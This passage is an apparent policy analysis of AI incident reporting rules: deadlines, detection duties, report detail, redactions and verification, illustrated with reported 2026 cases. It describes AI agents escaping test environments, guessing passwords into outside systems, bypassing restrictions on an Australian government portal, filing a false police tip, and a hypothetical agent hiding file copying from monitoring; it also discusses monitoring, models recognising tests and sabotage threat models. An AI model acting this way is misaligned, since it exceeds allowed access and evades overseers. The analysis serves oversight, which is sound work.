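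Aviation offers the best evidence for voluntary reporting. Since 1975, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports from pilots and other aviation workers, according to Wei and Heim. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish the people who file them. Workers can therefore admit mistakes at little risk.

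American railways copied the aviation model with much less success. NASA also ran their system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI companies compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical data, and have almost none of the labour unions that help run some aviation reporting programmes. Persuading six frontier developers to join is easier than persuading 800 railway companies, but if one of the six refuses, officials may get no reports from a large part of the field.

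A voluntary channel would work better under an agency that does not punish companies. Wei and Heim found that few systems served both learning and punishment well, because fear of punishment discourages the frank reports that learning requires. NIST could run the channel, since it sets standards and does not fine AI companies.

Voluntary channels can also collect reports from people outside the AI companies. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the aviation regulator, partly because at least ten other sources supplement its main reporting system. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach before OpenAI did. If businesses could report suspected attacks by AI agents in one place, officials might notice incidents that the developer missed or chose not to report. The state laws already let the public report critical safety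 incidents, but they define these so narrowly that the victim of a harmless break-in has little reason to think it qualifies.

Whether a report is mandatory should depend on how severe the event could have been, not just on how much harm it did. Developers should probably have to file a separate report for any theft of model weights and any case in which a model escapes a test environment and enters an outsider's system. Both are rare, fairly easy to recognise and potentially disastrous. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach, and officials would not have had to decide whether OpenAI's models had been deceptive.

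It is less clear whether the visa applications should require a report, since the model used a public form and did not break into anything. A mandatory quarterly count of uninstructed actions on outside systems would include them without requiring 20 separate reports. Anthropic could voluntarily explain why the practice form had failed and what the model did next. Officials who saw the same behaviour at several companies could then ask for more.

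Developers have reason to accept such a count in exchange for a short list of events that need individual reports. A count reveals less to rivals and plaintiffs than a detailed account of each failure, and it gives officials figures they can compare over time. The figures could still mislead, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more uninstructed actions than one that barely looks. With each count, the developer should therefore also report how many agent sessions it ran and what share of them it monitored.

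## When a report is due

When officials and developers negotiate a deadline, they have to settle how much time the developer gets and when that time starts. Political debate tends to centre on how much time. In New York, for instance, legislators fought to keep a 72-hour deadline instead of California's 15 days. But in several 2026 incidents the developer took weeks or months to notice what its model had done, and a deadline that starts only when the developer learns of an incident cannot shorten that delay.

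### What starts the clock

Suppose that on 1 March an AI agent copies files from a customer's server without permission. On 10 March an engineer at the developer notices odd entries in a log. By 12 March staff have learned from the logs that the agent also hid the copying from the company's monitoring, which gives them a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has happened. On 25 March a safety committee formally determines that the event meets the legal definition, and the investigation ends on 30 April. A legislature could count the reporting deadline from any of these five events.

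| Starting moment | Date | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 1 March | 4 March | 16 March |
| Detection | 10 March | 13 March | 25 March |
| Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 12 March | 15 March | 27 March |
| Formal determination | 25 March | 28 March | 9 April |
| End of the investigation | 30 April | 3 May | 15 May |

A 15-day deadline counted from detection expires on 25 March, three days before a 72-hour deadline counted from the committee's determination. Replacing 72 hours with 15 days always adds 12 days, while moving the start from detection to the end of the investigation adds 51 days in this example.

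Starting the clock at the event would be the hardest rule to manipulate, but in this example the 72 hours run out before anyone at the company knows there is something to report. Legislators therefore usually start the clock when the developer has some form of knowledge of the event. If the clock starts at a formal determination, the date is easy to establish from minutes or an email, but the developer decides when its committee meets. Starting it at the end of an investigation gives the developer even more control. A reasonable-belief test removes that control, because a court can ask what a sensible person would have concluded from the facts that staff had. However, officials need internal records of who knew what and when to apply this test.

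California's deadline runs from discovery, which SB 53 does not define. The developer in the example could argue that it discovered only odd log entries on 10 March, and that it discovered a critical safety incident only when it established that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. On that reading, the deadline would run from around the time of the committee's determination.

New York's legislators left less room for this argument. The 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Companies will normally have grounds for that belief before they reach a formal conclusion, so the reasonable-belief test will usually set the deadline. National Law Review advises companies to assess during their investigation whether the clock has started, rather than wait for final confirmation. It also suggests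 that staff record when the relevant facts became known, which would help both investigators and honest companies.

### First-notice deadlines

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out the two states' deadlines, which appear below with European and federal rules. The securities and infrastructure rules concern cybersecurity incidents, so they would cover few of the events that interest an AI regulator, but they show how legislators have handled the same choice elsewhere.

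| Rule | First notice due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, all from awareness that the model was involved | Voluntary; the AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay" |
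| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Not law |
| US securities rule on cyber incidents | 4 business days after a public company determines that an incident is material | In force |
| US cyber-incident law for critical infrastructure | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Passed in 2022, but binding only once a final rule from CISA takes effect |

Under the securities rule, the clock starts when the company decides that an incident is material, but the company must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, which limits stalling. Even a deadline in a statute may bind nobody for years, as with the infrastructure law, which still needed a detailed rule. CISA proposed that rule in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026.

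The European deadlines vary with the kind of harm. A developer has ten days to report a death but only two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The shorter deadline for infrastructure makes sense if the purpose of reporting is to help people respond, since a failure in a power grid may spread while officials wait for the report.

The American 24-hour deadlines apply only when people are in physical danger. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that these deadlines allow a state to respond quickly to an emergency. But if an agent still had access to a bank's payment system and nobody was in physical danger, a developer in California would have up to 15 days to report the incident, even as the losses grew.

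A deadline also needs a recipient and a penalty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites European data-protection law as a mature example because it combines a 72-hour deadline with a named authority and fines for failing to notify. In October 2026, the White House demanded that developers disclose incidents "immediately" but did not specify when the duty begins. A company that takes two months to notice an incident, then calls officials the same afternoon, could say it has complied.

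### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The company discovered this on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October, according to the police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until the company notified them. They then found it in the website's records, where a filter had marked it as spam.

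The tip therefore went undetected for 72 days, and the police heard about it nine days later. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, which is based on Anthropic's own report, says the company notified the police on 8 October, after finishing technical checks. The police say they met Anthropic's representatives that day, which may explain the difference in dates.

The tip does not seem to meet any legal definition of a reportable incident, but the table assumes that it did and that the police were the right authority to notify. It also assumes that detection, reasonable belief and any formal determination all fell on 28 September, which gives the developer the least time. The seven days in Moran's bill start on that date too.

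| Rule | Latest date for a report | Days after the tip | Would notice on 7 October have been in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 1 October | 75 | No |
| Critical-infrastructure law, 72 hours | 1 October | 75 | No |
| Securities rule, 4 business days | 2 October | 76 | No |
| Moran's bill, 7 days | 5 October | 79 | No |
| California, 15 days | 13 October | 87 | Yes |
| EU Code, longest deadline | 13 October | 87 | Yes |

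Anthropic could have met all these deadlines by reporting on 1 October, two and a half months after the tip. It could have met even a 24-hour deadline by reporting on 29 September, 73 days after the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", but most of that delay would not have violated any rule in the table.

The choice of deadline still matters for the nine days that followed. A delay that long would have broken New York's rule unless Anthropic lacked grounds for a reasonable belief until 4 October. The company could argue that it needed to check whether its model had sent the tip, and officials could reply that a matching entry in its logs gave it sufficient grounds.

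In this case the delay probably did little harm, because the tip never reached an investigator. If the filter had passed it on, detectives might have spent weeks looking for someone who did not exist, and a report in October would have come too late to prevent that.

### How long other incidents went unnoticed

The same pattern appears in other cases from 2026, though the division between slow detection and slow reporting varies.

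| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| OpenAI: breach of an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Google: access to three outside systems | May | Late July | About 2 to 3 months |
| Anthropic: break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months |

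In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got around the restrictions on a government website for health statistics. It reached non-public files, though not individual medical records. OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after learning of it on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), confirms that the access took place in June. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged learning of the suspected breaches in mid-August, which fits TechRadar's timeline.

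A deadline would have helped more here than in Philadelphia. A 15-day rule would have required OpenAI to report by 26 August, and a 72-hour rule by 14 August. But even if OpenAI had notified Australia on the day of discovery, that would have been 54 days after the breach.

Google's delay is harder to divide into stages. Its Gemini model entered three outside systems in May by guessing passwords or using login details it found in a public repository. Google said it learned of this in July from Irregular, the company running the tests, then investigated and told the affected owners and federal authorities, according to RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*. The public found out on 18 September, but Google may have told the owners and the authorities much earlier.

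Irregular's role raises the question of whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting period. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company confirmed that incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of one issue, and that it had told the developers in late July. If the law counts only what a developer's own staff know, a contractor that is slow to tell the developer about an incident postpones the deadline. Developers and officials could agree that a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's, or require contracts that oblige testers to tell the developer about suspected incidents within a day.

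Most of these incidents were discovered because one victim, Hugging Face, noticed an attack, and some might still be unknown if it had not. After Hugging Face disclosed its breach in July, OpenAI reviewed its past tests and found the Australian case, and Irregular reviewed its own work and alerted the four developers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had reached the open internet. It later extended the search to tests that used live websites, and in the autumn it found the false tip.

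### A duty to detect

No deadline in the first-notice table limits how long a developer may take to notice an incident. A duty to detect incidents would set such a limit. It could require a developer to log what its agents do on outside systems, search the logs within a set time, and keep them long enough for someone else to check.

The interval between searches can matter much more than the reporting deadline. If a developer searches all its logs every 90 days and each search finds every incident, an incident goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. With weekly searches, the average is 3.5 days, which is more than 41 days shorter. New York's and California's deadlines differ by only 12 days. If each search has only an even chance of finding an incident, the developer needs two searches on average, and the average delay rises to 135 days for quarterly searches and 10.5 days for weekly ones.

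A developer's search of its own records can miss an incident. Anthropic's first review overlooked a batch of records, according to SecurityWeek, and the company found it in August only while gathering material for METR's investigation. That batch contained the January break-in. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. A duty to detect would require a developer to settle both questions before testing begins.

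Automated monitoring can be faster than periodic searches. OpenAI said its current monitoring would have spotted the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review. An outside evaluator could test this claim by running the June logs through the current system.

Legislators could also leave the deadline alone and change what counts as discovery. American health privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known about it "by exercising reasonable diligence". If reasonable diligence for AI developers meant searching logs weekly, the law would treat the false tip as discovered by 25 July, and California's 15 days would have ended on 9 August.

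This approach has two weaknesses. Nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable monitoring of AI agents, and a log entry that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of millions at the time. The rule could also discourage companies from searching old records, since a developer that found a July incident in September would already be in breach. Officials should want to encourage searches like Anthropic's review, which went beyond what any law required.

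A safer rule would penalise developers that fail to keep and search their logs, and excuse late discovery by those that do both. GovAI's recommendations on data preservation and safe harbours would support this approach. Each incident report could also state when the event happened, and when and how the developer found it, so that officials could compare detection times across companies with almost no extra work.

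The parties could agree to a longer reporting deadline in exchange for a duty to search for incidents. A developer that searches its logs every week and reports within 15 days of finding an event will report it at most 22 days after it happens, provided the first search finds it. One that searches every quarter and reports within 72 hours may take 93 days. Developers might prefer the weekly search, which software can largely do, to writing a legal notice in three days. Officials would also learn of events sooner.

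The duty should probably begin with training, testing and internal use, where the incidents in the table took place and where logs contain few private conversations. It is harder to justify for released models, because a developer that monitors customers' agents must read some of what the customers do. It is sometimes impossible to fulfill, because a company that has published its model's weights cannot see how other people run it.

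### Speed against accuracy

The best argument for a short deadline is that someone else may be able to limit the damage. For 84 days, Services Australia did not know that it had a weakness to fix, or that an agent might have written files to one of its servers. Other developers may be exposed to the same fault, as four were through the contractor Irregular. A prompt notice from any of the four could have led officials to ask other developers whether they used Irregular too. Early reporting also helps investigators secure evidence before a company overwrites its logs or its staff forget details.

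OpenAI waited to share its findings with Australia because it wanted to give a full account, and later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. A company apologising to a parliament has reason to say such things, but the admission still counts against long delays, since OpenAI had the strongest interest in defending its decision to wait.

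One reason for a longer deadline is that first impressions are often wrong. Many people took the incidents at the four developers for separate escapes by different models. According to Constantin, OpenAI attributed its cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which left test systems connected to the internet while the models had been told they were in a simulation. An official who believed four companies had lost control of their models might have demanded a halt to training, when the immediate remedy was to fix one contractor's settings. A short deadline also takes engineers away from containing the incident, and a company that faces several regulators may have to write several notices in the same three days.

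Suppose a report with a serious error does society 100 units of harm, and the chance of such an error falls from 40% after one day to 5% after 15 days. Waiting the extra 14 days then reduces the expected harm from errors by 35 units. Each day of delay adds 0.5 units of harm if the incident is over and 10 if the damage is continuing, so the wait adds 7 units in the first case and 140 in the second. In this example, waiting is better only if the incident is over.

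| Days before the report | Chance of a serious error | Total cost, incident over | Total cost, damage continuing | Total cost, incident over and errors easy to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40.5 | 50 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 26.5 | 55 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 12% | 15.5 | 82 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 5% | 12.5 | 155 | 8.5 |

With these invented numbers, a developer should report after a day if the damage is continuing and after 15 days if it is over. The last column assumes that everyone treats the first notice as provisional, so an error counts for only 20 units. The best time to report a finished incident then falls to about a week, and three days is nearly as good. New York's 72-hour deadline is easier to defend because the Department of Financial Services lets developers amend their reports as they learn more.

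The calculation also suggests a better test for the shortest deadline than physical danger alone. A developer should have to report within a day if the event is continuing or if someone outside the company could act on the news. This test would have covered the Australian breach as soon as OpenAI found it, because the agency needed to examine its own systems. The Philadelphia tip could have had a longer deadline, since the police could do little except delete it.

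Prompt reporting by a developer is wasted if nobody reads the notice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and the agency took five more days to alert the national cybersecurity authorities. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, accepted that the government could handle the inbox better. An authority that requires reports within 72 hours should provide an address that staff monitor around the clock.

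The victim of an incident and the regulator may also need different deadlines. The state laws require developers to report to an authority but do not generally require them to tell the organisation whose systems their model entered, so a developer could meet California's deadline while the victim remained unaware. On 9 October, Trump administration officials said that AI companies must notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Telling the victim first is usually sensible, because the victim can then check its own systems, and a short factual message is enough to start.

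### Model reports and lead time

Deadlines triggered by an incident can miss problems that have no obvious starting date. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The state definition of a critical safety incident does not cover a safeguard that is missing for 11 months without causing harm. A report due on a fixed schedule gives a company a regular occasion to look for such gaps.

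The state laws accept a model report on the day of release, so a developer can publish the report and the model at the same time. Officials would then not read about the model's dangers until people were already using it.

If the report came earlier, officials could spend perhaps three days checking that it was complete, another week getting answers to questions, and two more weeks repeating the most important tests, possibly with an outside evaluator. A lead time of about a month would allow all of this, while one week would leave time for little beyond the check and some first questions. If the model was unusually good at finding software flaws, officials could also warn the companies that maintain the most exposed software.

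Lead time is less useful to an authority that cannot stop a release. Cal OES could ask a developer to wait, but the developer could refuse. Lead time might be more useful in New York, where, according to Gluck, the Attorney General can seek injunctions. With a few weeks' notice, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a release that would violate the developer's own safety framework.

Developers reasonably object that they often change a model until shortly before release, so a report written a month ahead might describe a model that nobody uses. They would also lose a month of sales on a product that a rival may soon overtake. The parties could address the first objection by agreeing to a draft report 30 days before release and a list of changes on release day. The lost sales are a real cost, but developers could accept it more easily if all of them bore it and if the longer lead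 time applied only to models much more capable than their predecessors.

European officials learn about a model earlier. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will meet it. That can happen during training, months before release. The notice does not contain test results, but the AI Office can use it to plan its questions. Where the Code allows a late model report, the developer must send an interim version first and the full one within 15 business days.

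The word "release" can cause disputes. The state laws use the term "deploy", which means making a model available to others for purposes beyond developing or evaluating it. If a developer gives a model to a dozen partner companies for their daily work, the report is probably due then, even if the public gets access months later. If the partners only test the model, the duty has not yet begun. A developer that wants to postpone its report therefore has a reason to call an early launch an evaluation.

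### Models in use before release

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before any model report is due. Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 and released a version in June (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic has also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release. A report due at release would never cover Model 2, so the internal-use summary is the only scheduled report that would.

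New York's Department of Financial Services currently asks for these summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If a developer starts using a new model on 2 January 2027, the summary is due on 30 April, 118 days later. If it starts on 31 March, the last day of the quarter, the wait is 30 days. The average wait is about 75 days.

Suppose the developer releases the January model after two months, on 2 March. It must publish the model report that day, 59 days before its confidential summary is due. DIGIT would learn about the model from the public report, and the summary meant to warn officials about internal use would arrive after that use had stopped being the main concern. California requires a summary every three months by default, with no similar grace period, but officials there could still wait about 90 days.

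Quarterly reporting gives a developer 30 days after the quarter ends to collect results from several teams, and a summary of three months' changes can reveal a gradual trend that would be hard to see in separate notices. But it works poorly for a new and much more capable model. A large developer must already review its assessments of catastrophic risk before using such a model extensively, so it has something to report on the first day of that use.

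Developers could therefore agree to send a short notice within a week of starting extensive internal use, and leave the explanation to the next quarterly summary. In the January example, officials would hear by 9 January instead of 30 April. The notice would need only the date of first use, what staff were using the model for, and the conclusion of the risk assessment. A developer may not know in the first week how widely its staff will rely on the model, but it can report what it has already allowed the model to do.

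## How much detail, and who may see it

A notice that gives only the conclusion of a risk assessment can reach officials within a week, but they cannot judge whether the conclusion is right without knowing how the developer reached it. A more detailed report takes longer to write and read, and it may expose secrets. Developers and officials therefore have to agree on how much detail to include and who may see it.

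### Four levels of detail

A developer can support a safety claim with a bare conclusion, a summary with reasons, the underlying evidence, or direct access to its systems and staff. One such claim might be that a new model does not materially help an attacker break into a company's network.

If officials receive only this conclusion, they can check little more than whether and when the developer made the claim. SB 53 still bans large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report them to the authorities, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. But the Attorney General would struggle to prove that a claim containing the word "materially" was false.

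In a summary with reasons, the developer might add that it asked 40 people with little hacking experience to attack a practice network. Five of the 20 who used the model succeeded, as did four of the 20 who used only a search engine. Officials can then check whether the reasons support the conclusion, and in this example they barely do. With groups this small, the model could have raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points, given the usual 95% margin of error. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, officials could rule out an increase of more than about 13 points.

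The evidence would include the instructions, the transcripts and the scoring rules. Suppose the developer counted an attack as successful only if the person copied a particular file, but the transcripts show that another six people in the model group and one in the search group broke into the network without finding it. Counting every break-in as a success raises the model group's total from five to 11 and the search group's from four to five. Officials could not have discovered this from the summary alone.

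With direct access, officials or an outside evaluator could rerun the test with the model's safeguards switched off, or ask the engineers what else they had tried. They might learn that the developer ran a second test with experienced hackers and left it out of its report. Transcripts alone would not reveal this, because the developer chooses which ones to hand over.

| Level | What officials can check | What they still have to trust |
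|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | That the developer made the claim, and when | Everything behind the claim |
| Summary with reasons | Whether the reasons support the conclusion | That the summary is accurate |
| Evidence | Whether the summary matches the records | That the records are complete |
| Access | Whether a new test gives the same result, and whether the developer left tests out | That staff are candid and that the access covers the right systems |

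### What each document must contain

The state laws require very little detail in an incident report. The developer must explain why the event meets the legal definition, but doesn't have to explain what caused it. If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable in California, OpenAI could have written that two models left a test environment and entered another company's systems, without explaining how they got out. A report like that would serve as a warning, but it wouldn't contain enough for another developer to learn from.

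For internal use, the phrase "a summary of any assessment" sets no length or minimum amount of evidence. One developer could send a paragraph and another 50 pages, and both could plausibly claim to have complied.

The EU's Safety and Security Model Report must contain much more. The company must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and describe its security measures and how it uses the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office may therefore learn something about internal use even though the EU requires no separate internal-use summary.

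The Code also requires evaluation results, an explanation of how the company ran and scored each evaluation, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the company cannot pick flattering ones, and the AI Office can ask for more than five. If a problem appears in 10% of transcripts, five samples have only a 41% chance of including it, while 50 would almost certainly include it.

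| Document | Required content | Level of detail | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| State incident report | Date, why the event qualifies, short statement, whether in internal use | Little more than a conclusion | State authority |
| State internal-use summary | "A summary of any assessment" | A conclusion or a summary with reasons, as the developer chooses | State authority |
| State model report, large developers | Summaries of risk assessments and results, role of outside evaluators | Summary with reasons | Public |
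| EU Model Report | Justification of risks, uses, security measures, evaluation methods and results, random samples | Summary with reasons, plus some evidence | AI Office |

Under the Code, the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and small companies may qualify for simpler ways to comply. Proportionality saves work on harmless models, but someone has to judge the risk before knowing the details, and at that point only the developer can.

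### The IAPS standard for internal-use reports

State law specifies little about internal-use summaries, so researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote a standard for them in April 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. The developer writes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that using the model inside the company is acceptably safe.

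The argument covers two threats. The model might misbehave on its own, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor, or an employee might misuse or steal it. For each threat, the developer asks whether the model or the person has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | Test scores, share of real engineering tasks it can do, ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems to be unmonitored, log of observed misbehaviour | Permissions, monitoring, tests of the controls |
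| An insider misuses or steals it | Help it gives beyond public models, resistance to jailbreaks | Staff vetting, record of security violations | Number of people with access, logging, defences against manipulation |

Suppose an unreleased coding model has the means to insert a hidden flaw into software. The developer might argue that the model has no motive, because it behaved well in a hundred tests where it appeared to be unobserved, and little opportunity, because two people review every change. If the model later turns out to recognise such tests, that weakens the argument about motive but not the one about opportunity.

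Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to weaken first, because models keep improving. Arguments from opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly tests its own controls by attacking them. They expect arguments from motive to matter most in the long run, though motive is hard to measure because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims.

Four of the writing rules would make a report much easier to check. Under them, a developer would present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, state its uncertainty, explain why it left out any listed kind of evidence, and put its prompts and scoring criteria in a technical annex. The rule on omissions matters most to a regulator, which otherwise cannot tell a withheld result from a test that nobody ran. It would also reveal when a developer made no assessment and so, on a literal reading of SB 53,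 does not have to provide a summary.

The standard limits the work by requiring more detail for larger changes. A new and much riskier model requires a full safety case within 14 days. In a quarter with little change, developers need only update the figures and state that the old argument still holds. They can also reuse recent expensive studies.

The standard requires the developer to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. If public models become dangerous, a dangerous internal model can pass. The comparison makes sense for an outsider who could use the public model anyway, but less so for a model that can reach the company's training systems, which the public cannot access. Officials who adopt the standard should therefore also ask for the absolute level of risk.

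No law requires anyone to follow the IAPS standard, and its recommendations are meant to exceed the legal minimum. DIGIT could use its power to write rules to adopt parts of it. Developers would probably resist the sections on how far AI has automated their own research, because they would have to disclose figures that rivals want to see, such as the computing power spent on experiments that AI designed.

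### Who sees which version

The state laws handle sensitive material by giving different readers different documents. In New York, a developer may redact a public report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public security or national security, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The developer must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. California's rules are nearly the same.

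The duty to justify redactions works only if the justification is specific. "We removed confidential information" could describe almost any redaction. "We removed two paragraphs on how we monitor agents, because an agent that read them could avoid detection" gives readers the subject and the reason, so they can judge whether the missing text might change the conclusion.

A company can keep the full text without giving it to anyone. If officials suspect in 2030 that the company used a redaction in January 2027 to hide a bad result, the text should still exist, but they would have to obtain it from the company, perhaps through a court. By then the model may be long out of use.

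Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information they receive under the Code.

Delaney and colleagues would divide the confidential material further by putting insider threats in a separate annex. A description of how a company vets its staff and watches for theft could guide a thief, and companies rarely publish the results of attacks on their own security for the same reason. Delaney and colleagues also advise developers to consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the report, since a published account of monitoring could end up in the next model's training data.

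METR's method of marking redactions is better than the statutes'. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) includes a table of the important evidence that the evaluators could and could not discuss. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Legislators could require the same of developers. Readers would then know whether a redacted passage was a minor technical detail or the main support for a safety claim.

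### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

That study also shows what each side has at stake. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and most of the METR staff who worked on the study judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

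Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR.

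Developers' argument for withholding some details is self-serving but reasonable. If a report explained which use of AI agents had doubled a company's pace, competitors could copy it within months. A report on a model's skill at finding software flaws could help criminals if it named the flaws. Disclosure can increase danger as well as reduce it, and the developer may be the only party that knows which passages would increase it.

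The public's case for seeing more detail rests on Anthropic's own risk report. METR compared the public version from August with the private one and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

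McCandlish's argument does not justify that difference. Reading "roughly two" instead of "less than two" does not help a rival speed up its research. A public conclusion that sounds more confident than the confidential one misleads readers without protecting any secret. A developer can have legitimate reasons to keep its methods secret, and should therefore be free to withhold them as long as its public and confidential reports state the same conclusions with the same certainty. Officials who have both versions could check this in an afternoon.

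The argument from imitation is also much weaker against showing the evidence to a regulator, because regulators do not build models. The main worry with regulators is leaks. If each body that holds a document has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, sending it to five bodies raises the chance of a leak to nearly 10%. Officials can reduce this risk by reading sensitive material at the company instead of taking copies. They learn more from this direct access than from a long written report, and it may put fewer secrets at risk.

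### Verification instead of longer reports

If officials can check a few claims thoroughly, they need less detail about the rest. This is the idea behind the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to California in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, explains that the state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check what the companies claim.

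Spot checks can work even when officials check only a few claims. Suppose a report makes 100 factual claims and ten are false. An official who checks five at random has a 42% chance of finding a false one, and checking 20 raises the chance to 90%. A developer that knows this will be careful with all 100. But if only one claim is false, 20 random checks have just a 20% chance of finding it. Officials should therefore always check the claims on which the overall conclusion depends, and choose the rest at random.

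SB 53 so far relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It gives Cal OES no general power to inspect a developer's systems and requires no audit. Singer and colleagues consider the act a first step and think California needs a stronger evaluation system and better information on serious incidents.

#### What METR's reviews changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report are the best available test of what verification adds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the company's safeguards or alignment training. In IAPS terms, the reassurance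 came from the models' limited means, so it weakens as models improve.

They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall verdict on risk stayed the same, but the reasons for it changed. The new reasons matter to a regulator deciding what to do next, because a company with weak monitoring should improve it before its next model, even if the current one is harmless.

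A summary can therefore sound complete but omit the facts most useful for judging it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is far longer than anything state law requires. It has more than 60 pages on misalignment, with an appendix on monitoring and a section on its own limitations. More pages of the same kind would not have made up for the missing examples.

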